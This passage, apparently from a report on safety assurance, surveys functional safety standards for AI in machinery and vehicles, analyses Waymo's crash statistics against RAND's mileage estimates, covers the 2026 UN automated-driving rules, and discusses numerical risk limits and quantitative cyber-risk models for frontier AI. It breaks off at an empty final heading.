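ISO and IEC are preparing a successor to the report, TS 22440, because the report contains no requirements that a manufacturer could comply with. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German notice of the project, the first part of TS 22440 will set requirements covering the properties, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures for three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function guards, and in tools for designing and checking safety functions. Manufacturers will use the document together with existing functional safety standards. BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems — Requirements*, the original proposal, cited the lack of comprehensive requirements as a reason industries find it difficult to adopt AI.

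The second part of ISO/IEC's document on functional safety and AI systems will provide guidance, and the third will provide examples. The committee was still drafting in 2026, and comments on the third part closed on 11 April, according to *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. If the next edition of IEC 61508 comes out before the ISO/IEC document, manufacturers will be allowed to use some forms of AI before the accompanying requirements are published.

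### Automotive levels and the early count of usable techniques

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Engineers judge how severely a malfunction could injure someone, how often a car is in a situation where it would matter, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. These judgements give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest, or a grade that requires only normal quality management. The ASIL determines how strongly the standard recommends each software technique. For example, it highly recommends graceful degradation, in which a system keeps working in a reduced way after a fault, at levels C and D, but highly recommends independent parallel redundancy only at D. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists ASIL D beside 10⁻⁸ failures per hour and ASIL A beside 10⁻⁶. ISO 26262 sets such targets for random hardware failures, so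 these figures are not failure rates for software.

In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) explain that the principle behind the levels is that the remaining risk will be acceptable if developers work with enough rigour. The principle doesn't depend on measuring the software's error rate, but it does depend on usable techniques, which the two had already checked with a colleague.

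In their earlier review, *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) counted 75 software techniques in the standard. Of these, 34 apply to individual units of software, the only place where they thought machine learning should be allowed. About 40% of the 34 made sense only for written code. For instance, a rule against using one variable name for two purposes has no counterpart in a trained model. Other techniques, such as testing values at the edge of the permitted range, carried over unchanged. Engineers can also inject faults into a neural network by breaking its links or changing its weights. A walk-through, in which reviewers go through the program step by step, would need adapting because they cannot read the weights.

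The 2018 report counted 83 methods and looked separately at verification, which checks each design step against the one before, and testing. Salay and Czarnecki gave a highly recommended method twice the weight of a recommended one and averaged the results over the four ASILs:

| Situation | Share of verification methods still usable | Share of testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
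| A specification, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian detector usually has both problems, because nobody can write a complete rule for what a pedestrian looks like or read the rule that the network has learned. Salay and colleagues did not score this combination, but they suggested partial specifications as a remedy. For example, if no pedestrian is taller than nine feet, developers can reject any detection that is.

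These figures show which techniques engineers can carry out, not which ones prevent accidents. Dropping the rule on variable names does no harm if a project has no variables to name, but it is much more serious if reviewers can no longer find a dangerous mistake by reading the design. A count of techniques reflects that difference only as far as the standard's own recommendations do.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

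Standards committees have since worked on the gap that the review described. ISO 21448, which became a full standard in 2022, covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, such as when a working camera system fails to recognise a person. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as PAS 8800, extends both this standard and ISO 26262 to AI, and one annex analyses the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning.

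PAS 8800 leaves the hazard analysis to the existing vehicle standards, and it does not explicitly use the usage levels and classes of TR 5469. It adds steps after the hazard analysis, in which developers trace the causes of errors in the AI, derive safety requirements for it, and manage data sets through their own life cycle, from requirements and design to maintenance. They also monitor the system in service and periodically reconsider whether the safety argument still holds. An updated model may need new training, validation and approval before it goes back into cars.

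PAS 8800 concentrates on how to build an assurance case for each project rather than specifying everything that developers must do. The committee believed that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for anyone to write detailed process or product requirements that would achieve an acceptably low risk. This approach differs considerably from the software tables in ISO 26262, where the level determines in advance which techniques developers should use.

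ISO marked PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026. On 7 October it registered two parts of a planned international standard, one for definitions and one for general requirements. According to ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, the general requirements will apply to any AI technology, and later parts will refine them for particular methods such as machine learning. A separate project on methods and metrics for evaluating AI in vehicles began in June, according to ISO's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

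### A level that depends on the task

Diemert and colleagues proposed a different extension in *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which combines the ordinary SIL with the complexity of the AI's task. They assess complexity by the variety of the inputs, which they call input entropy, and by output non-determinism, which is roughly how uncertain the correct output is. Developers use the resulting "AI-SIL" to select techniques for building and checking the component.

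The robot arm shows why complexity might matter. A light curtain, a row of beams that a worker interrupts on entering, could do the same job as the camera. Both would need SIL 1 because the hazard is the same. With 16 beams, the curtain's controller has 65,536 possible input patterns, and the right response to each is clear. A greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible values, and two people may disagree about whether a half-hidden shape is a worker. The camera's network would therefore get a stricter AI-SIL than the curtain's controller and need more demanding techniques.

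This corrects a weakness in the black-box method, which does not account for how hard it is to check a component's inner workings. But complexity is still a poor guide to the failure rate. Two networks that do the same job with the same camera would have the same AI-SIL even if one missed one worker in a hundred and the other missed one in ten thousand.

### Whether the recommended practices work

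All of these schemes work only if the practices they require reduce dangerous failures. If a stricter level only adds work, it makes the component more expensive and no safer. Evidence that such practices reduce failures was already limited for conventional software, where the good service record of aircraft does not show how much each objective contributed.

TR 5469 gives reasons for caution about learned components. Attackers can make a network misread an object by putting stickers on it. Two of several proposed defences, MagNet and Defense-GAN, try to remove the disturbance from the input, but the Bureau of Indian Standards text notes that both have failed in some scenarios. Human supervision can also make a system less safe. In one example, a driver who does not know that the road is icy takes over from an automated car because it seems too cautious.

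Redundancy has a similar problem. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, list ways to make redundant networks differ, including separate teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors. These precautions are sensible, but given Knight and Leveson's results, developers cannot assume that networks built this way will fail independently.

Developers of learned components have an advantage over developers of ordinary code because they can test a practice by experiment. They could train several networks with the practice and several without it, then compare their errors on the same images. If the practice cut the error rate from 1% to 0.5%, each network would make about 50 errors on 10,000 test images instead of 100. Repeating the experiment on other tasks would show whether the benefit was general. Such a comparison would be expensive for the objectives in DO-178C,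 because well-developed programs fail too rarely.

The experiment would still not show that the practice works at the level safety requires. The robot's network may miss only about one worker in 900,000, and a practice that halves common errors may not reduce the rare ones that remain. TR 5469 also warns that seasonal changes or a replacement sensor can degrade a model that performed well in development.

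PAS 8800 addresses the difficulty by asking developers to justify their choice of practices for each system. Salay and colleagues suggested that a standard should specify what a technique is meant to achieve and let developers find a mature method that achieves it. Both approaches are reasonable, but they make auditing harder, because judging whether a new argument is convincing takes more expertise than checking a list of techniques, and two auditors may well disagree.

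If the equipment allows it, engineers can avoid the problem by moving the network out of the safety function. If the robot has a light curtain that stops the arm whenever anyone enters, the network can slow the arm beforehand so that the curtain has to stop it less often. The SIL 1 claim then applies to the curtain, and a mistake by the network results in some lost production time. A car on a public road has no equivalent of the light curtain.

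## Automated driving: counting failures by the mile

A driverless taxi recognises pedestrians, cyclists and other cars with trained neural networks. Its makers can still apply the levels in ISO 26262 to the brakes, the steering and the ordinary code. But the most persuasive evidence about the driving itself has come from counting crashes, a statistical method that aviation has never required for software. Until recently, no driverless fleet had driven the enormous number of miles this method requires.

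### RAND's 275 million miles

The best-known estimate of the distance dates from 2016. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research institute RAND, took as their benchmark the 32,719 people who died on American roads in 2013, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They then applied the formula for a failure-free test, with miles in place of hours. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier than that, the cars must drive

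−ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which a fleet as safe as human drivers would reach after 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Google's 55 test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so some 4 million miles without one would be enough to establish safety with respect to injuries. Kalra and Paddock did not expect any car to have a perfect record. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale, and urged regulators to write rules that could change with the technology.

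### What Waymo's record supports

Google's project became the taxi company Waymo, which reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo's figures for the end of March add up to about 221 million, so the fleet drove about 50 million miles in three months. At that pace, it would cover RAND's distance in about 16 months.

Waymo takes its crashes from the reports that US regulators require and counts them whoever was at fault. It compares them with police records from the same counties, giving more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, and leaves out freeways. Its researchers published this method in a peer-reviewed paper covering the first 56.7 million miles, which found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. The newer data give the following rates per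 million miles. The upper limits follow from the number of crashes, and the last row uses RAND's national death rate:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Upper limit on Waymo's rate, 95% confidence | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 182 | about 1,023 | 0.76 | 3.77 |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 0.029 | 0.21 |
| Death | 3 at most | about 3 | 0.011 if none, 0.029 if three | 0.011 |

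The evidence for fewer injuries is strong. Even the upper limit for Waymo's rate of serious crashes is less than a seventh of the human rate. About 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate when comparing all injury crashes. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious crashes. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo describes as still under peer review, its cars also had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

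Waymo says it has too few miles to compare deaths, and it does not separate fatal crashes from other serious ones. If none of the three serious crashes was fatal, the record at the end of June was 3.5 million miles short of RAND's distance, or about a week of driving for the fleet. If one was fatal, the distance rises to 435 million miles, and the fleet would need about ten more months without a death to reach it. If all three were fatal, the distance rises to 711 million miles, which would take just over two more years without a death. The national rate is also a rough benchmark because it includes freeways and rural roads, and it is based on people killed, whereas Waymo counts vehicles involved in crashes.

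Injuries are much easier to count than deaths, but a ratio of deaths to injuries taken from human driving would probably be wrong for Waymo, because its cars have a different mix of crashes. They had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers, but only 48% fewer in which the front of one vehicle hit the rear of another. These front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. About one in 18 human injury crashes is serious, compared with about one in 60 of Waymo's.

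Simulation offers some indirect evidence. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how faithfully the simulation reproduces real traffic.

### Why airliners cannot follow

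Driving RAND's 275 million miles at 25 miles per hour would take 11 million hours. Showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 3 billion hours, about 270 times as many. That is more hours than most types of airliner will fly in their service lives, so the result would come too late to be useful.

Cars also provide more events to count. A fleet of automated taxis has enough minor crashes to show within weeks if safety has worsened, while an airliner may fly for years between events that suggest a catastrophic software error. Automated cars can be compared with the drivers they replace, whose crashes the police have recorded for decades. No such record exists for the program that moves an airliner's elevators, because no person ever did that job in the same way.

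But the human standard may be too lenient. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought it would be a disaster if driverless cars killed even 320 people a year in Germany, a tenth of the present toll. They also describe an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her under a taxi run by Waymo's competitor Cruise, which dragged her for several yards. Cruise lost its licence to operate in the city, although its poor initial response to the accident probably contributed.

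Bloomfield and Rushby therefore think it plausible that driverless cars will have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than people. Showing a hundredfold improvement would take 27.5 billion miles without a death, or about 135 years at Waymo's present pace. A much larger fleet could do it sooner. The International Energy Agency forecasts at least 700,000 robotaxis by 2035, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. If each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover the distance in under ten months, but all 700,000 would be on the road before the improvement had been shown.

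### Updates, new cities and late evidence

Waymo's totals combine every version of its software. If each update restarted the count, as in a reliability test, a version that stayed in service for three months would have driven about 51 million miles. If it had no serious crashes in that distance, its serious-crash rate would be below 0.06 per million miles with 95% confidence, still well under the human rate. The same distance is nearly useless for assessing deaths, because an update that made the taxis as deadly as human drivers would have an almost 60% chance of going three months without a death.

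Waymo replies that researchers routinely combine versions, and even manufacturers, when they study technologies such as automatic emergency braking. Combining versions is reasonable for judging whether Waymo's taxis have reduced injuries so far, but it doesn't establish that the next release is safe. Waymo relies on checks before release for that. Updates can also improve safety. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if the vehicles stay in service meanwhile and some repairs are imperfect.

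A new city changes the operational profile. Human drivers have nearly four times as many serious crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. In its September 2025 data, Waymo (2025) left Atlanta out of the comparison because its cars had driven too few miles there. By June 2026 they had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a serious crash. Human drivers would average about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance, with a 15% chance of having none. Atlanta's own record is therefore weak evidence about serious crashes, and the case that the taxis are safer than human drivers there rests mostly on data from the other cities. None of the five cities gets much snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars stay on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

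The evidence also arrives only after the public has taken the risk. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would be involved in about three deaths while driving RAND's 275 million miles. Waymo therefore describes its crash data as retrospective and uses a safety case to decide beforehand whether a release is safe enough. It also cites another RAND study, which modelled the effects of delay and found that introducing slightly safer cars early would prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones. That argument assumes that the cars are already somewhat safer than human drivers, which nobody can know from road data at the start.

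### Bootstrapping

A new system usually starts with few vehicles, so its developers do not have to justify its whole lifetime of use on the first day. In *bootstrapping*, they first justify a small deployment, then use each period of safe operation as evidence for a larger one.

Aviation engineers need confidence in 10⁹ hours of safe operation. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb is that, given strong prior confidence in a system, a period of safe operation justifies running it for about ten times as long. Under this rule, 10⁴ hours of testing are enough to justify the first year in service. If that year passes safely, its hours justify about ten times as many more, and the fleet would reach 10⁹ hours in five steps.

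Waymo's growth looks similar from the outside. Its researchers compared its cars with human drivers at 7.1 million miles, then at 56.7 million, and the total is now 271.3 million. The important question is whether the results at each stage justified the driving that followed.

The safety engineer Philip Koopman objects that bootstrapping is unsound if it rests only on tests and accumulating experience. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no prior opinion shows why. Suppose that a fleet has driven a million miles without a fatal crash and cautiously extends its total by 5% at a time. Each step has about a 95% chance of passing without one. But reaching 275 million miles takes about 115 such steps, and the chance of completing them all is

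1 / 275 ≈ 0.4%,

the same as if the company had attempted the whole distance at once. Taking small steps makes each one look safe without making the whole programme any safer. They do give the company more opportunities to stop, but only after something has gone wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that prior assurance repairs the argument. If engineers have good grounds to be 95% confident that a system contains no dangerous fault, it has at least a 95% chance of completing every step, however many there are. Engineers can then use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how much confidence each safe period adds. Koopman accepts bootstrapping on these terms, so the two sides agree about the logic.

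Bloomfield and Rushby agree that early users bear more risk, but consider this ethical because the estimated risk must be tolerable from the first day, and experience then reduces the estimate. This is easier to defend for passengers, who choose to ride, than for pedestrians, who are exposed to the risk without choosing it when an automated taxi drives down their street.

The reply works better for aircraft than for cars, because an assessor cannot credibly claim that a trained network is free of faults, and nobody expects a taxi fleet never to have a fatal crash. The assessor would have to start with a belief about the crash rate instead.

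Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that a new fleet's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, and gives the remaining 10% to the possibility that it is ten times the human rate. After 50 million miles without a death, that 10% shrinks to about one in 2,000. If the feared rate is only twice the human rate, the same miles reduce the 10% to almost 4%. Gradual deployment can therefore rule out a disastrous system fairly quickly, but it takes much longer to detect one that is moderately worse than people. The assessor needs evidence from before deployment to justify the initial 90%, such as simulations, track tests and trials with a human driver ready to take over.

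### How standards combine the two kinds of evidence

Under ISO 21448, the standard for harm that occurs without a malfunction, developers decide in advance how much evidence they need. They set an acceptance criterion, the risk they will tolerate, and then a validation target, such as a distance driven without a certain event. For example, a company might accept one injury per 100 million miles from cars that brake for no reason. If one in a hundred of these false brakings injures somebody, they may happen no more than once per million miles. For 95% confidence, the validation target would then be about 3 million miles without false braking. Bloomfield and Rushby write that the experiments behind such validation are often massive but still incomplete, since developers cannot try every situation.

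The US standard UL 4600 requires a safety case and connects it to experience on the road through *safety performance indicators*. Each indicator is a measurement that has a threshold and is tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt even if nobody has been hurt. ISO/PAS 8800, which covers the AI components of a vehicle, also combines an assurance case with monitoring in service.

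Indicators use events that are common enough to count. Suppose a safety case claims that the taxis pass too close to a cyclist no more than once in 100,000 miles. A fleet driving 50 million miles in a quarter should then record at most about 500 such passes. If an update pushed the rate a fifth above that limit, the company would see about 600, far more than chance would explain. The update's effect on the number of deaths might take years to detect. But close passes are an informative indicator only if they lead to injuries, and that link needs its own evidence.

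### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted identical rules on automated driving systems under two international agreements. According to The Korea Herald, more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted, all in favour. Once one of these countries has approved a car, the others will accept it without further checks. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted for the rules under the 1998 agreement, which does not require them to accept each other's approvals. The website GlobalAutoRegs lists the two texts as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

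UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must run an audited safety management system over the product's whole life, show that the product poses no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring and reporting its performance on the road. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records a chair of the group that drafted the rules explaining at a March meeting that the rules rely more on these measures and the safety case than on strict pass-or-fail tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft set no single performance figure that every system must reach.

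The UN rules set their standard in words, requiring the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This is stricter than the standard in Waymo's data, which is the average of all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo says nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. The difference may not matter much for a fleet with so few serious crashes. If careful drivers had half as many serious crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's rate would still be about 90% lower than theirs. But a system only slightly better than average could fail the UN standard, and its crash record would not reveal this.

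GlobalAutoRegs summarises a proposal for the official guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they applied the standard, and authorities would not presume that any one approach was better. Two companies could then get approval with quite different ideas of a careful driver. The proposals also refer manufacturers to existing documents on safety performance indicators, which could make their reports easier to compare.

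The UN working party's secretary expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027. Its members were due to consider a draft of the guidance in September 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). A follow-up group will discuss safety cases and monitoring in service at its first session in December (agenda on GlobalAutoRegs). On 30 July, China published a mandatory national standard that will apply to new types of vehicle from July 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs). Before the vote, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) asked for public comments on the UN draft and how it might relate to future domestic action.

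Authorities will learn much less from monitoring small manufacturers than from monitoring Waymo. A company whose cars drove 10 million miles a year would need more than 27 years without a death to pass RAND's test, and it would replace its software many times in that time. The regulator of such a company will have to rely mainly on the safety case and on events far less serious than a death.

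## Numerical risk limits for frontier AI

Some researchers want a numerical limit on the risk from *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, most of them large language models. The makers of general-purpose models, however, have no record of harm comparable to the crash counts that police and operators can keep for a taxi fleet. One model may help both a student with an essay and a criminal with a phishing email, and the worst harms people fear from such models have never happened.

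### Proposed limits

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe how a limit could pair a harm with the highest probability of that harm that a company may accept. In one of their examples, a model may add no more than a certain number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. They don't specify either amount because they consider regulators the most legitimate people to choose them. This limit covers only the increase that the model causes, since cybercrime existed before AI. For a new danger, such as a model that escapes human control, the limit would cover the whole risk.

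*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) favors eventually stating risk tolerance in money, such as a maximum chance per year of a certain amount of damage. Until estimates are good enough for that, it accepts a probability attached to a harm described in words. Its example is a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a large language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. If the risk stayed at that limit, such damage would happen about once a decade.

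The limits for human extinction are far stricter. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell reasons that if people accept one chance in ten million per year of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Shortform's summary of an interview with him (2025) also gives one in 100 million as an annual limit.

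Russell concludes that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. The same article quotes estimates of the chance of catastrophe from the heads of AI companies, including 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google. Even 10% is ten million times one in 100 million, well above Russell's ratio. His figures fit a 10% risk spread over a century, which is about one in a thousand per year. The quoted estimates have no time period, so comparing them with an annual limit requires assuming one.

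With about eight billion people alive, an annual extinction risk of one in 100 million amounts to an average of 80 deaths a year. Each person's annual risk would be only one in 100 million. According to Koessler and colleagues, many regulators allow an industry to expose an individual to an annual risk of death of one in a million, so that limit alone would permit 100 times as much extinction risk as Russell would.

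Bloomfield and Rushby suggest 10⁻¹² for existential risk, a thousand times stricter than aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition. They call the figure speculative because the right value depends on how many systems are in use, what people do with them and what harm they could cause. They give no unit but compare the figure with hourly failure rates. If it is an hourly rate, one system running all year would have a risk of 8.8 × 10⁻⁹, within Russell's range. A million copies that each added the same risk would bring the total to nearly 1% per year.

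Regulators in other industries do not agree on a single risk limit that could be used for AI. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹. British rules on transporting dangerous substances are at the lenient end, and Swiss rules for tunnels and fixed installations are at the strict end.

The European Union's official acceptance criteria for frontier models contain no numerical limit. Providers can choose to follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, they must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but the estimate may be a word such as "moderate". They then decide whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the model with capability tiers that they have defined.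 Including risk estimates in the tiers is optional.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that each provider decides how much risk to accept but must decide in advance, so it cannot relax its criteria just before a release. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, offers a template for meeting the Code. The template's sample tier for cyber offence covers models that can carry out attacks of a certain sophistication by themselves, and it doesn't specify a probability of harm.

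The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that miss some of what the model can do, and safeguards that people get around. A provider that has not estimated how risk grows with capability will find it hard to say how wide the margin should be.

### Estimating the risk in steps

Nobody can measure the chance of a rare catastrophe directly, so analysts divide the route to it into steps. For each step, they estimate the probability that it succeeds if all the earlier ones have. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sequence:

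P(all steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 after step 1) × P(step 3 after steps 1 and 2) × …

This multiplication does not require the steps to be independent, because each probability already takes the earlier successes into account. The calculation for separately written programs, which Knight and Leveson's experiment undermined, did require independence.

Suppose that criminals use an AI model to attack an electricity company. All the numbers below are invented, and each best estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction:

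| Step | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable group tries such an attack during the year | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| It gets the model's help despite the safeguards | 0.067 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| It breaks into the company's office network | 0.033 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| It reaches the computers that control the grid | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| It cuts the power for at least a day | 0.067 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
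| All five | 0.0000012 | 0.0003 | 0.073 |

Tests of the model can inform estimates for the middle steps. The first step depends on what criminals want to do, so its estimate has to come from police records, intelligence and expert judgement.

The best estimate is three chances in 10,000 per year. If all five estimates behind it are too high by a factor of three, the true figure is about one in 800,000. If all five are too low by the same factor, it is about one in 14, which is 59,000 times as high.

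Independent errors would partly cancel out. If each factor of three marks a 90% range and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the product extends a factor of 3^√5, or about 12, in either direction. The range is then 0.000026 to 0.0035, which still spans more than a factor of a hundred. The average over this distribution is about 0.0009, three times the best estimate, because the high values raise the average more than the low ones reduce it.

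The experts' errors may well not be independent. If they underestimate how good the model is at hacking, they will probably set three or four of the probabilities too low, and the true range will be closer to the wide one.

Measuring one step exactly would narrow the range only from a factor of 12 to a factor of 9, because four steps would still be uncertain. Developers mostly test what their models can do, and more of this testing will leave most of the uncertainty unless there is also better evidence about attackers and defences.

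Even so, such a rough estimate can show whether the risk meets some limits. Every value in the table's bottom row meets a limit of 10% per year, like the one Campos and colleagues use as an illustration, and every value exceeds a limit of one in a million. The result is unclear for a limit of one in a thousand. The best estimate is below that limit, but even if the errors are independent, there is about a one in five chance that the true figure is above it. The estimate also covers only one route to a power cut. To judge the total risk to critical infrastructure, analysts would have to add the other routes, including any they have not thought of.

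### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an early trial of the method, describes a six-part scenario in which criminals attack a large corporation, but the researchers asked experts about the probability of only one step. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to complete models of nine kinds of attack.

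Each model calculates expected annual damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attempt. The researchers divided the probability of success into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords. They first estimated each quantity for attackers with little or no useful AI, mostly from data on cybercrime over the previous two or three years. A specialist reviewed each baseline.

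They then asked how the quantities would change as AI improved, using two benchmarks to represent its skill. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. For example, an expert might estimate the chance that ransomware attackers would break into a small or medium-sized business if their model could solve a certain Cybench puzzle but none harder.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a *Delphi study*, in which experts make separate estimates, discuss them and then estimate again. For each quantity, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The ransomware model had ten quantities and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had up to 50 sets of estimates to make. The process took weeks or months.

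Repeating this for all nine models would have taken far too long, so for the rest, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible ones. A computer then drew values at random from each estimator's stated range, multiplied them, and repeated this many times to get a distribution of total damage. This technique, called *Monte Carlo simulation*, avoids the common mistake of multiplying best guesses. People asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value, and multiplying the most likely values does not give the most likely total or the average.

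In seven of the nine models, attackers with the best AI of the time caused more expected damage than attackers without it. Expected damage was significantly higher still if the AI could solve every task in both benchmarks. In some scenarios AI mainly increased the number of attacks, and in others it made them more likely to succeed or more damaging.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1 while a number of attackers has no upper limit. Their estimates also differed more as the benchmark tasks got harder, and a limit on the risk from future models would depend on those estimates.

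Claude's probabilities were close to the human ones, but it often predicted smaller increases in the other quantities, and therefore a lower total risk. Its estimates were also more certain than the humans', especially for very capable AI. Agreement among the five roles Claude played is weak evidence, because they may share the model's errors, as copies of a program do.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their benchmarks do not test social engineering, in which an attacker tricks people into giving access, so the estimates for that step are extrapolated from other skills. Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers can use everything the AI is capable of, either by getting past its safeguards or by modifying a model that anyone can download. This assumption is cautious, but it means the risk models cannot be used to estimate how much a company's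 safeguards reduce the risk.

A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), is meant to cover the EU Code's other systemic risks too, including weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The researchers started with cyberattacks partly because the risk is well suited to quantification. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still listed unsolved problems throughout the risk management process.

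### Two readings of the software precedent

Aviation's experience with software can seem to count against numerical risk limits for frontier AI. Engineers could not show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, and regulators did not ask them to. There is even less to measure in frontier AI, so on this reading a numerical limit would fail as it did for software.

The formula for a failure-free test supports this pessimism. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of extinction is below one in 100 million per year, the same AI would have to operate for 300 million years without causing extinction. Even a limit of 10% per year on the chance of damage to critical infrastructure would take about 30 years without such damage to confirm, and both the models and the attackers would change in that time.

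But numerical limits on failure rates have worked for some software. British nuclear regulators still use them, and testers can show that software meets a limit that is not too strict. Littlewood and Strigini wanted to keep the numerical requirement even where testing could not show that software met it.

On a more hopeful reading, aviation dropped the failure probability only for software and kept it for the aircraft as a whole. The same arrangement for frontier AI would have an overall risk limit, with capability thresholds and required safeguards below it in place of software levels. Koessler and colleagues recommend something close to this, with companies setting risk limits, using them to help choose capability thresholds, and relying mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. They found a similar arrangement in US nuclear regulation, where officials use numerical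 safety goals to judge whether plants need new requirements.

Campos and colleagues cite aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour and convert it into one catastrophe per 114,155 years of flying. This figure is up to 100 times too strict, because regulators apply the limit to each of up to 100 catastrophic failure conditions, not to the aircraft as a whole. A total risk limit for frontier AI would need a similar division. If a government accepted a total risk of one in 1,000 per year and recognised 20 dangerous scenarios, the limit for each would average one in 20,000 per year.

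The hopeful reading describes aviation more accurately, but the overall failure probability it relies on reflects little of the risk from software. In the elevator example, the calculated figure covers only hardware failures. Engineers can calculate a good part of an aircraft's risk this way. Hardware failure hardly matters in a frontier model, where nearly all the risk comes from the model's behaviour and from what people do with it. If AI developers copied aviation exactly, their calculation would leave out almost all the risk they were worried about.

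Campos and colleagues therefore propose a more ambitious framework than aviation's. Once a regulator has set the risk tolerance and testers have measured a model's capabilities, a risk model determines how effective the safeguards must be. Nobody has derived the objectives for Level A software from 10⁻⁹ in this way. IEC 61508 comes closer by pairing numerical targets with techniques, but no measurements support the pairings. For AI, the link between risk tolerance and safeguards would depend on estimates like those in the cyberattack study.

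### Attackers, missing accidents and new models

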